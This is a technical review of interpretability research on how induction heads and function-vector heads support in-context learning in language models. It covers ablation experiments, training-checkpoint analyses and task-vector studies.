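|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Recursion | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| Word pairs, two labels | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, four labels | 78.3% | 55.2% | 76.5% | 40.8% | 71.4% |

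Removing about ten heads (1%) lowers accuracy by up to 32 percentage points, and removing about thirty (3%) brings accuracy on the letter tasks close to the 50% expected from guessing. InternLM2 loses less when 1% of its heads are removed, 15 points on repetition, but loses up to 36 points when 3% are removed.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring the benefit of examples as accuracy with ten examples minus accuracy with none. When the task was to judge whether a sentence is subjective, removing the 1% of Llama's heads that ranked highest for induction cut this benefit by 64%, compared with 12% for random heads. On sentiment classification, removing the top induction heads cut the benefit by 113%, so the model was slightly less accurate with examples than without them.

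In a further experiment, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but blocked the attention pattern typical of induction, so that a token could no longer attend to tokens that had followed earlier tokens of its own category. This did nearly as much damage as removing the heads in most Llama settings, and usually more in InternLM2. They take this as evidence that the heads work by prefix matching and copying. However, at the final colon, the block prevents attention to the demonstrations' labels, which function-vector heads also attend to. If some of the chosen heads were both induction heads and function-vector heads, the block would have disabled their function-vector role too. Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure function-vector scores, and they say their experiments can't show whether induction heads are the only mechanism at work.

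### Two kinds of head with correlated scores

Yin and Steinhardt scored every head for both roles in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. Their *induction score* is a version of the prefix-matching test, with 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ followed by the same tokens again, $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$. For head $h$,

$$S_I(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} A^{h}_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$$

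Here $A^{h}_{\,r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$ is the head's attention from the second occurrence of a token to the token that followed the first occurrence. The score is this attention averaged over 1,000 sequences and divided by the head's total attention, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The function-vector score is the average indirect effect from Todd and colleagues' swap test. Yin and Steinhardt ranked heads by induction score and by function-vector score, and took the top 2% on each as the induction heads and the function-vector heads. The two groups have no heads in common in seven of the twelve models, and share 5% to 15% of their heads in the other five. The induction heads tend to be in the early-middle layers and the function-vector heads slightly deeper.

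The lack of overlap means little in the smallest models. Pythia 70M has 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 5% overlap is one head. Chance alone would give less than half a head on average.

The scores are nonetheless related. In most of the models, function-vector heads rank at around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads rank similarly on function-vector score. These percentiles somewhat exaggerate the resemblance, because most heads score close to zero on both measures, so a head can outrank 90% of them with a modest score.

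### Removal with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test the model. They removed between 1% and 20% of heads by replacing each head's output with its average over the task prompts. Removing the heads with the highest function-vector scores reduced accuracy most, removing those with the highest induction scores reduced it less, and removing random heads reduced it least. The effects of the first two removals converged as they removed more heads.

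The correlation between the function-vector and induction scores explains much of this convergence. In a model with 1,024 heads, a function-vector head at the 90th to 95th percentile for induction ranks between roughly 51st and 102nd on the induction list. Removing the top 2% of that list would leave the head in place, but removing the top 10% would include it. Accuracy would then fall partly because some of the removed heads were function-vector heads.

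Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the removals *with exclusion*. When removing heads by induction score, they skipped any head in the top 2% by function-vector score and removed the next eligible head on the list instead. When removing heads by function-vector score, they skipped the top 2% by induction score. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads with exclusion did about as much damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop.

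The gap in importance between function-vector heads and induction heads widens with model size. In Pythia 70M, the two kinds of head matter about equally. Function-vector scores show no such trend and are unusually low in Llama 2 7B, the largest model, so comparing heads' swap-test scores across models is a poor way to judge how much each model depends on them.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier experiments, including Crosbie and Shutova's, credited induction heads with effects that came from heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. This is plausible when 10% or 20% of heads are removed. It is less convincing for the top 1% in Llama 3 8B, which is about ten heads. If the overlap there is as small as in Yin and Steinhardt's models, only one or two of the ten would be function-vector heads, and they would have to cause most of a 32-point drop. The difference in tasks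 may matter more. Crosbie and Shutova asked for labels such as "Foo", which are unrelated to the input and appear in the demonstrations. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as antonyms and capitals, have answers that aren't in the prompt.

### Why the two measures rank the heads differently

Yin and Steinhardt also measured the token-loss difference after each removal with exclusion, using 10,000 texts. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of the ranking by task accuracy. The gap between the two effects narrows as models get larger. In models with fewer than 160 million parameters, neither removal had much more effect than removing random heads.

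Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, found the same reversal in three newer models of about 3 billion parameters. One is a conventional transformer with 36 layers. The second began training with four layers and reached 36 by copying blocks of them, and the third runs eight of its layers twice. They also removed 9% of the heads, with exclusion, and measured how much the loss rose at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. Beyond the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads raised the loss early in the text, and the increase then levelled off. Removing induction heads raised the loss less at first, but the increase grew with position.

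This pattern explains the reversal, because the token-loss difference subtracts any damage that is the same at both positions. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Invented example | Loss at token 50 | Loss at token 500 | Token-loss difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads removed | 3.00 | 2.60 | 0.40 |
| Function-vector heads removed | 3.30 | 2.90 | 0.40 |
| Induction heads removed | 3.05 | 2.85 | 0.20 |

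Removing function-vector heads makes the model predict worse at both positions but leaves its token-loss difference unchanged. Similarly, in Kapl and colleagues' conventional model, function-vector heads matter more than induction heads even for tokens late in the text, but induction heads rank first by token-loss difference. A group of heads can therefore score low on this measure either because the model doesn't need them or because it needs them from the start of the text.

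In the other two models, induction heads overtake function-vector heads at later positions. Removing many induction heads also reduces accuracy on tasks shown by example more in these models than in the conventional model, although function-vector heads still matter more for these tasks in all three. How much a model relies on induction heads thus depends on how its layers were formed as well as on its size.

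### Tasks that need literal copying

Induction heads could matter a lot for some tasks and very little for others, and an average over 19 tasks would hide this. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) separated two kinds of copying in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. *Token induction heads* copy one token at a time, while *concept induction heads* copy the meaning of a whole word, even if the word spans several tokens.

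To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues wrote prompts in which a string of random tokens comes before a word such as "waxwing", which the tokenizer splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". The string then appears again, followed by "w" alone. They took a head's output at the token just before this second "w" and inserted it at the same position in a prompt whose first half they had replaced with other tokens. If "ax" became more likely two tokens ahead, the head had probably carried the whole word. To find token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the effect on the next token. Few heads score highly on both tests. In Llama 2 7B, token heads attend to the next token to copy, while concept heads attend to the last token of the next word.

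They then gave the models a list of ten words and a second list to complete with translations, synonyms, antonyms, or the same words again. Removing concept heads from Llama 2 7B damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. Removing token heads made the model fail at copying nonsense tokens, with little effect on the tasks that depend on meaning. The model could still copy English words after either removal, since it can use either type of head to copy them. Two of the other models behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

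With 32 token heads removed, the models began to paraphrase. When asked to repeat a Python loop, Llama 3 8B wrote different code that does the same thing. Literal copying is thus essential for arbitrary strings, but a model can often do without it when the content is meaningful. This fits the large losses on Crosbie and Shutova's letter patterns, where the individual letters have no useful meaning.

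Concept heads are closer to function-vector heads than token heads are. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score also has the highest function-vector score by a wide margin. Across all heads, the correlation between the two scores is positive but weak, and the two groups have different effects on translation. Feucht and colleagues inserted head outputs from a Spanish-to-Italian prompt into a Japanese-to-Chinese prompt that asked for a different word. Outputs from the top 80 concept heads made Llama 2 7B translate the Spanish prompt's word into Chinese. When the researchers inserted outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German prompt's word into English.

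The function-vector heads therefore supplied the target language, and the word came from elsewhere. An injected function vector would also rely on the rest of the model for the word, which is still available from the query in a zero-shot prompt.

### What the removals leave in place

Yin and Steinhardt's exclusion rule never removes a head that is in the top 2% on both scores. These heads may contribute a lot to accuracy, but the experiment can't show whether they do so as induction heads, as function-vector heads or by combining the two roles. The rule protects only the top 2% by function-vector score, so a large removal of induction heads can still include function-vector heads just below that cutoff, which makes the small effect of such removals more notable.

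The two scores also measure different things. A high function-vector score means that a head changes answers on tasks shown by example, while a high induction score only describes where a head attends in random text. We would therefore expect removing function-vector heads to hurt accuracy more. Scoring and testing use separate tasks, which ensures that the heads matter beyond the tasks used to select them, though four of the 19 test tasks are variants of ones in Todd and colleagues' collection. The comparison with random heads avoids the problem of comparing two different kinds of score, so it is better evidence that induction heads without a function-vector role contribute little.

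Mean ablation also leaves some information in place. Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over task prompts, so the average keeps whatever those prompts share, including their layout, and mainly removes what distinguishes one task from another. Crosbie and Shutova averaged over ordinary prose, which would remove information about layout too and may account for some of the damage they saw. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they set the outputs to zero, so their ranking doesn't depend on the choice of average.

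When removing a head has little effect, other heads may have taken over its function. Crosbie and Shutova describe an earlier experiment in which researchers removed up to 70% of the heads from a 66-billion-parameter model with little decline on a range of tasks. Other heads could presumably take over what many of the removed heads did. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B can make up for the loss of some induction heads on tasks where the pattern lies in the meaning of words. Removing three induction heads even improved performance on letter patterns of the kind Crosbie and Shutova used, so small and large removals can have opposite effects.

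Other heads can compensate for the ones removed, which makes a small drop in performance harder to interpret than a large one. If removing function-vector heads causes a large drop, the model does depend on them in normal prompts, and other heads have not made up for their loss. If removing induction heads causes almost no drop, the model may not use them for the task, or it may use them but have other heads that can replace them.

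### Writers and cancellers

Removing heads can also have little effect because the removed heads counteracted each other. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found this among heads that respond to the task in three Pythia models (410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters). The prompts contain four labelled pairs of digits, such as "3,5,A" and "1,2,B", followed by a pair for the model to label. In one family of tasks, the label depends on a rule such as whether the digits add up to more than 7, and in the other, on whether their sum is a multiple of some number.

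Wang measured how far the model favours the right label $y_+$ over the wrong one $y_-$:

$$R = \log p(y_+) - \log p(y_-)$$

After a first screening for heads whose outputs bear on the choice of label, Wang paired prompts that have the same query but demonstrate different rules. For each pair $i$, $R_i^{\text{clean}}$ comes from the prompt with the original rule and $R_i^{\text{corr}}$ from the prompt with the changed rule. $R_{h,i}^{\text{direct}}$ is the value after an intervention on head $h$'s direct contribution to the answer. The head's effect is

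$$d_h = \operatorname*{mean}_i \frac{R_{h,i}^{\text{direct}} - R_i^{\text{corr}}}{R_i^{\text{clean}} - R_i^{\text{corr}}}$$

*Writers* have a reliably positive effect of at least 0.05, so they push towards the answer that is correct under the original rule. *Cancellers* have a reliably negative effect of at least the same size and push away from that answer. Wang counted 54 writers and 27 cancellers over the six combinations of model and task family, with some heads counted in both families. Wang then set the outputs of each group to zero on 500 new prompts per combination. The table gives the change in $R$, in nats, and the accuracy before and after removing the cancellers.

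| Rules and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy without cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold or equality, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| Threshold or equality, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| Threshold or equality, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% | 65.4% |
| Multiples, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% | 59.0% |
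| Multiples, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% | 58.2% |
| Multiples, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% | 59.8% |

Removing the cancellers raises accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the smallest model on the first family, the effects of the two groups cancel almost exactly, so an experimenter who removed both together would see no change in $R$ and might conclude that none of these heads mattered.

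The gains in accuracy should be interpreted cautiously because the models barely do these tasks. Many of the rules also give one label much more often than the other. For example, only one in eight pairs of digits is equal. If the digits and rules are drawn evenly, a model that always gave the label for "rule not met" would score about 61% on the first family and 71% on the second, and none of the three models does better than that before any heads are removed. Removing heads could therefore raise accuracy just by making the model favour the more common label. The accuracy changes are also less consistent under mean ablation. Removing cancellers that way changes accuracy by between −0.2 and +7.4 points, and removing *writers* raises it in all three models on the second family. The changes in $R$ are more consistent, with the same sign for each group in all six combinations under both methods.

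A head's role also changes with the task. When Wang removed the first family's cancellers in Pythia 410M on antonym prompts, the score of the right antonym fell by 1.56 nats, so this group helps with antonyms although it hinders the digit rules. On country-capital prompts, the group was again suppressive.

These results bear on the practice of adding head outputs into one vector. Wang didn't select heads by the usual function-vector score, and we don't know how much the two selections overlap. The swap test leaves out heads that consistently suppress the right answer, so the function vector would contain the support for an answer but not the suppression that a full prompt also produces. It might therefore push towards the answer harder than the demonstrations do. But the same heads are used for every task, so a head selected because it helps with antonyms could suppress the right answer on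 another task, and its average output would still be added to that task's vector. Choosing heads separately for each task would avoid this, but the tasks would no longer share a common set of heads.

### Induction over roles and functions

The induction score can miss some heads that appear to work like induction heads, but with something more abstract than a token. These heads seem to find an earlier case and carry over what came next.

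*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examines off-by-one addition, in which every sum in the demonstrations has an answer that is one too high. To continue the pattern, the model must do the addition and then add one. A group of heads writes this extra step into the residual stream at the equals sign. Each head makes a different set of digits more or less likely, and only their combined effect amounts to adding one. These heads carry an operation, as function-vector heads do, and pick it up from earlier examples in a similar way to induction heads. Similar heads appear in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models.

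Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared such heads directly with both standard kinds. They studied Llama 3 70B on patterns of arbitrary tokens that follow the form ABA or ABB. After two complete examples and the first two tokens of a third, the model gives the right last token 95% of the time. Yang and colleagues describe three steps:

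1. *Symbol abstraction heads*, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example and mark the last one by its role, as a repeat of the first token or of the second.
2. *Symbolic induction heads*, in middle layers, attend from the final position to the last token of each example and predict which role comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads*, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

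To find the symbolic induction heads, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same token ends each example but has a different role. Swapping a head's output at the final position changes the answer if the head carries the token's role, but not if it carries only the token. Removing the highest-scoring heads of any of the three kinds quickly brought the probability of the right answer to zero. Removing the lowest-scoring heads from the same layers had a similar effect only when nearly all the heads in the model were removed.

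Across all heads, the symbolic induction score has a correlation of 0.82 with the function-vector score, but only 0.13 with prefix matching. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads. However, they computed the function-vector scores on the same ABA and ABB patterns. Both scores therefore measure the effect of swapping outputs at the same position on the same task, so a high correlation is to be expected. It doesn't establish that the heads carrying function vectors for antonyms or capitals also predict roles. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads also keep some information about particular tokens, so the roles they carry are not fully abstract.

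The three steps suggest how copying and function-vector heads can both be necessary for one answer. The symbolic induction heads determine the answer's role, and the retrieval heads copy the token that fills it. Removing either group would ruin accuracy, though only the first group identifies the task. Injecting a vector makes the symbolic induction heads less necessary. In Wessel's injection experiment, which used the same two patterns, removing the retrieval heads cut accuracy on ABA from 86% to 13%, while removing the symbolic induction heads cut it only to 65%. On ABB, removing the symbolic induction heads made no difference.

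## How the two kinds of head develop during training

To see how the heads developed their roles, researchers score the same heads in checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The Pythia models suit this work because each size has 154 public checkpoints, from random weights to 300 billion tokens of training, as *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) notes. Yin and Steinhardt used eight checkpoints from each of seven Pythia models.

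### Which heads appear first

In all seven models, induction heads appear at about step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. The average induction score of the top 2% of heads rises sharply, then levels off or falls slightly. Function-vector heads appear at about step 16,000, after roughly 34 billion tokens, and their scores rise slowly until the end of training. Accuracy with ten demonstrations starts to improve at about the time induction heads appear and keeps improving throughout training.

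Other work supports this order. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) tracked two of the same models through 22 checkpoints. The score for attending to the previous token, the first half of the induction mechanism, jumped from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000, and induction followed within the same window. Kapl and colleagues also found that function-vector heads emerge later than induction heads in their newer models.

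The onset at step 16,000 is less certain than the order in which the two kinds of head appear. The eight checkpoints are far apart, so the true onset could be much earlier. A head's function-vector score also depends on whether later layers can use its output, so a head might encode the task well before step 16,000 and still score close to zero.

Copying probably explains some of the gain in accuracy between the two dates, since four of Yin and Steinhardt's 19 test tasks ask for information given in the prompt, and others have so few possible answers that the right one often appears among the demonstrations. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with 1 billion parameters using the Pythia recipe and tested them on prompts that never show the right answer. In two of their runs, accuracy stayed below 3% until step 3,000 and then began to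 rise. Copying could therefore explain the earliest gains, but these models were producing correct answers that weren't in the prompt long before step 16,000.

### Heads that change roles

Yin and Steinhardt also traced individual heads and found that many of those that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of the heads that remained induction heads. As the function-vector scores of the first group rose, their induction scores fell. Heads that finished as strong induction heads had low function-vector scores at every checkpoint, so none had developed from function-vector heads.

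The one-way pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Almost no head has a high function-vector score before step 16,000, long after the induction heads have formed, so there was little opportunity for a function-vector head to become an induction head. A falling induction score is also not specific to heads that change roles. In Şahin and colleagues' normally trained model, many heads' prefix-matching scores peaked sharply early in training and then declined.

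Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures. The first is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads: the model learns the simple matching rule, then some heads develop a more useful mechanism from it and stop using it. The second is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism, so the heads that seem to change roles do both jobs. Their induction scores would then fall because their attention serves several purposes.

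The first conjecture fits how individual heads change during training, and it fits the small effect of removing induction heads from fully trained models. Function-vector heads also lie deeper in the network, as expected if they are a more complex mechanism built on a simpler one. The main evidence against the conjecture is that some function-vector heads have low induction scores throughout training, so a head can evidently become a function-vector head without first being an induction head.

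The second conjecture explains why the two scores are correlated, and why Todd and colleagues found heads in GPT-J that score well on both. Yin and Steinhardt object that removing function-vector heads without high induction scores still greatly reduces performance, which should not happen if the combination is what matters. But many of the heads they removed probably still ranked above most others on induction, so the experiment doesn't show that these heads performed only one function.

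Both conjectures could be right about different heads. One could test which applies to a head that seems to have changed roles by removing it while the trained model reads repeated text. If the model got worse at predicting the repeats, the head would still be doing some induction.

### From order to cause

Induction heads appear at earlier checkpoints than function-vector heads, but this doesn't show that function-vector heads need them to form. Both kinds might depend on something else, such as previous-token heads, with function-vector heads taking longer to learn. Removing induction heads from a finished model doesn't answer the question, because a model might need them only while it is learning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly distinguishes a head's importance at one checkpoint from the effect of its formation.

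Testing for a cause requires changing training itself. Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that induction heads could form more easily, and the improvement in the token-loss difference shifted to match. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) fixed chosen activations throughout the training of small transformers and traced the sudden appearance of induction to three parts of the circuit that each develop smoothly. Neither experiment concerned function-vector heads. For those, Yin and Steinhardt proposed removing induction heads during training. If function-vector heads then failed to form, or formed much later, induction would be a necessary stage.

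Şahin and colleagues found that induction heads are hard to remove during training. They first added a penalty for prefix-matching attention. When they computed the penalty on random sequences, the model learned to avoid prefix matching on those sequences but kept copying in ordinary text. When they computed it on the training text, prefix matching fell, but the model learned to copy by attending one position away from the usual place. They also tried resetting any head whose prefix-matching score passed 0.3, but a model with 160 million parameters then developed three times as many induction heads as usual.

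They then removed the incentive to copy instead. Their method, HAPAX, leaves a token out of the training loss if it completes a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text. If "Ada Lovelace" appears twice, for instance, the model gets no credit for predicting the second "Lovelace" (treating each name as one token). With $\mathcal U$ as the set of remaining positions, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal U} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

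This excludes 31.7% of the training tokens. A stricter version also excludes pairs made of similar tokens, which raises the share to 52.5%. The intervention suppressed copying. At step 5,000, the normal model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time and the HAPAX model 13.3%. A control that left out the same number of tokens at random scored 93.5%. Twelve of the normal model's 128 heads scored above 0.8 on prefix matching at some point in training, compared with one in the HAPAX model.

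The table gives average accuracy with five demonstrations on 34 tasks that require more than copying. In the last column, the right answer never appears among the demonstrations.

| Model and training | Ordinary prompts | Right answer not shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, normal | 20.6% | 15.1% |
| 1B, HAPAX | 19.5% | 22.1% |
| 1B, stricter HAPAX | 10.9% | 12.8% |
| 2.8B, normal | 23.0% | 18.4% |
| 2.8B, HAPAX | 25.2% | 30.3% |

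The last column exaggerates HAPAX's advantage. In a two-label sentiment task, for example, hiding the right label leaves five demonstrations that all show the wrong one, which is bound to mislead a model that copies. The normal 1B model's accuracy on that task falls from 64.6% to 2.7%. But HAPAX also does better on tasks where hiding the answer makes no difference, such as the past tense (78% against 55%) and plurals (77% against 64%). The stricter version does worse overall, perhaps because it discards much useful training text along with the repeats.

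With HAPAX, accuracy on prompts that don't contain the answer began to rise at about the same time as with normal training. Function-vector heads still formed, and removing them did more damage than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. This is strong evidence that function-vector heads can develop without an earlier burst of strong induction heads.

A weaker form of the first conjecture could still be true, because HAPAX reduces induction without eliminating it. Şahin and colleagues didn't follow individual function-vector heads through training, so some of those heads may have passed through a weak induction stage. The models also do poorly on many of the tasks. On antonyms, the normal 1B model gets 0.7% right and the HAPAX model 2.2%, so the result is only weak evidence about how a model learns to do that task well.

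A further experiment suggests why some prefix matching persists. Şahin and colleagues took the layer 4 output of the normal model at step 5,000, which contains previous-token information, and inserted it into the same model with its random starting weights. The highest prefix-matching score in the later, untrained layers rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the heads that responded most were among the strongest prefix-matching heads at the end of training. Some heads thus start with a slight tendency towards induction, which appears once earlier layers supply the right information. An early induction score might partly reflect this tendency, rather than a stage the head must pass through.

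### Several phases in a two-layer model

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks let researchers follow the process in more detail. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Induction Heads*, trained a model with two attention layers and a small classifier. Each of three tasks assigns labels to 64 classes of item in its own way. A prompt shows four labelled items from one task and then a query, so the model must work out which task applies. With one head per layer, accuracy rose in three jumps:

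1. At 30–40%, the model ignores the demonstrations and answers from the query alone. With three tasks to choose from, it can do little better than guess.
2. At about 75%, it also attends to the labels in the prompt, but not to which item each belongs to.
3. At 100%, the first layer combines each item with its label, and the second layer gathers the combined pairs.

The second phase works by elimination. Take a simpler case with two tasks and $K$ classes, where every class has its own label and no class appears twice in a prompt. The query has two possible labels, one under each task. Under the true task, the wrong one belongs to one of the other $K-1$ classes, and four of these are in the prompt. The model therefore sees the wrong label, and can rule it out, with probability $4/(K-1)$. Otherwise it guesses, so its accuracy is

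$$\frac{4}{K-1} + \frac12\left(1 - \frac{4}{K-1}\right) = \frac12 + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

This gives 79% for eight classes and 56% for 32, close to what Minegishi and colleagues measured in models restricted to this mechanism. Because the mechanism does not use the pairing of items and labels, it also works when the labels are shuffled. Better accuracy with demonstrations therefore does not by itself show that a model has inferred the task from the pairs.

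In the final phase, the first layer does the same job as a previous-token head, so the circuit differs from an induction circuit only in its second layer. If language models work similarly, the two kinds of head could develop in sequence because they share this first step, without one arising from the other. With two heads per layer, the jumps in accuracy smoothed out, but the attention patterns still changed abruptly. Pythia's attention patterns could also change abruptly while its accuracy rises gradually. Minegishi and colleagues argue that these circuits are connected to task vectors, but they didn't test this by extracting or injecting a vector.

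### When a usable task vector forms

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, looked for the task vector itself. They trained a 12-layer transformer on linear regression with 16 input dimensions, divided into four sets of four. Only one set affects the output in any one prompt. A model that identifies this set can solve the problem from about four examples; otherwise it may need 16.

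At first, the model's internal states at layer 5 were similar for all four sets, and it treated every prompt as a 16-dimensional problem. One set separated from the rest at around epoch 10 and the other three at around epoch 40. Each time, the model's error fell as it switched to the easier four-dimensional method. Han and colleagues then replaced the layer-5 state with the average for another set. Midway through training, swaps among the three unseparated sets did no harm, but swaps between them and the first set raised the error sharply. By the end of training, swapping in the average for any wrong set raised the error sharply. The model thus learned to represent the task at the same time as it learned to act on that representation.

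Separate vectors did not always form. When the sets overlapped, their states were still partly mixed at the end of training. In a model trained on several kinds of regression, the states for linear, sparse linear and leaky ReLU problems (the last a bent version of the linear kind) overlapped heavily, although the model solved all three. Removing heads one at a time showed that the model relied on many of the same heads for these problems. The model presumably did not need to distinguish tasks it could solve in the same way. In checkpoints of OLMo 7B, a real language model, the task could be identified more reliably from the states as the model's accuracy on it rose, and both improved gradually.

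Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, found another limit. They trained small transformers to predict biased dice, regression problems and Markov chains (sequences in which each token depends only on the one before). For tasks seen in training, the state was close to a weighted average of task vectors, with weights that tracked each task's probability given the prompt. For new tasks, the models used directions almost at right angles to those vectors, but only after training on enough different tasks. The task-vector description failed for brackets scattered among random tokens, where the next bracket depends on a long history.

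Whether a usable task vector forms also depends on the prompt's layout and the model's depth. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers on linear functions, sine functions and arithmetic on tokens. They copied the state at one position in a prompt with examples over the state of a placeholder token before a query with no examples. In a three-layer model trained on linear functions, this gave a mean squared error of about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions. It worked only if the training prompts had the placeholder at the start and nothing between each input and its output. With a separator, like the arrow in "hot → cold", they found no usable vector. They suggest that the arrow's meaning makes it a natural place for a pretrained language model to summarize the task, but that the separator did not serve this purpose in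 their small models.

For linear functions, the vector was clearest in models with three to five layers, and with about as many examples as it took for the error to stop falling. With more layers or more examples, the information seemed to spread out. Eight-layer models still learned from examples, but injecting a single state gave nearly random answers, so a failed injection doesn't mean the model has failed to learn the task.

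Yang, Lin and colleagues got a task vector to form by adding a term to the training loss that measures the model's error after the vector is injected. The eight-layer models then did nearly as well with the vector as with the examples, as long as the training targeted a middle or late layer. The added term didn't hurt performance on ordinary prompts, and it improved performance when the task changed partway through a prompt.

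## Tracing how the heads build the vector from the examples

The swap test intervenes at the final position, after the model has processed most of the prompt. Researchers study the earlier steps by cutting connections between chosen positions in the prompt and measuring how well the model still does the task. The steps they find form the pathway that an injected vector would have to replace.

### Cutting the connections between examples

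Bakalova and colleagues used five tasks that Gemma-2 2B does well: copying a word, capitalizing it, giving a verb's past tense, naming a country's capital and naming an athlete's sport. They cut connections between positions by changing part of the attention computation. A head computes a *query vector* (distinct from the query, the prompt's new input) at the position that attends, and a *key* and a *value* at each position it could attend to. The match between query vector and key sets the attention weight, and the value determines what the head copies. To cut the connection from position A to position B, they replaced A's keys and values with ones from a prompt of random words, but only for attention coming from B. They made each cut in every head and layer at once.

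They began with a minimal pathway, the *parallel circuit*. Each output reads its own input, and the final position reads the outputs and the query, so no demonstration can affect another. They then restored some connections between demonstrations and, for each task, chose a simple circuit that came close to the full model. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations.

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit |
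|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 96% | 96% (parallel) |
| Past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Athlete to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalization | 99% | 55% | 97% |

Each figure comes from 100 test queries, so a gap of a few points means little. Contextualization clearly matters for the capitals and capitalization tasks. Letting each output attend to the earlier outputs is enough for capitalization, but the capitals task also requires each input to attend to the input before it.

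The need for contextualization depends on the model too. In Gemma-2 27B, the parallel circuit gets only 34% on capitalization, compared with the full model's 100%. On capitals it gets 80%, close to the full model's 89%. The larger model can evidently recognize the capitals task from separate pairs.

### What travels along the connections

Bakalova and colleagues also had the final position read outputs from other valid pairs for the same task, instead of random words, and accuracy held up. The final position therefore takes information about the task from the outputs, regardless of the particular words. When it read outputs from mismatched pairs, such as "France" with "London", four of the five tasks failed, but naming an athlete's sport kept over 90% of its accuracy. For that task, the information that the inputs are athletes and the outputs are sports seems to be enough.

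The connections between demonstrations mostly carry this kind of information about types, and sometimes the task itself. On the capitals task, the model did as well with other countries in place of the earlier ones, but worse with random words in their place. Some of this information reaches the answer through the query. In one test, when the final position read a version of the query that had followed random words instead of countries, accuracy fell from 79% to 58% with three demonstrations and from 80% to 73% with ten.

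An injected vector doesn't restore this information to the query. But the loss may be smaller in a zero-shot prompt than in this test, because having no earlier words is probably less misleading than random ones.

### One sub-vector per demonstration

Wang and colleagues examined how the demonstrations combine at the final position, using six models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families. They computed a function vector for each prompt by summing the outputs of the function-vector heads on that prompt alone. They then blocked attention from the final position to every demonstration except one, leaving the query visible, and summed the same heads' outputs again. This gives a *sub-vector* $v_i$ for demonstration $i$. With $n$ demonstrations, they fitted the full vector $v$ as

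$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ depends only on the demonstration's position in the prompt, and all prompts in a batch share the same weights. For a batch of five-demonstration prompts, the fit has five adjustable numbers, while each vector in Gemma-2 2B has 2,304 dimensions. In that model, the mean cosine similarity between the fitted and actual vectors is at least 0.925, and the mean $R^2$, the share of variation that the fit explains, is at least 0.875.

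A head's output is by definition a weighted sum over positions, but the attention weights depend on the whole prompt, so the fit is not guaranteed. Hiding four demonstrations could change how the head processes the fifth, and weights that work for one prompt could be wrong for another.

Wang and colleagues also tried to fit each vector with sub-vectors from other prompts. The cosine similarity was still often 0.80 to 0.85, and $R^2$ 0.70 to 0.80. When they scrambled the sub-vectors' directions instead, the fit collapsed. Much of the fit therefore comes from what all sub-vectors for a task have in common, which helps explain why a function vector averaged over many prompts works.

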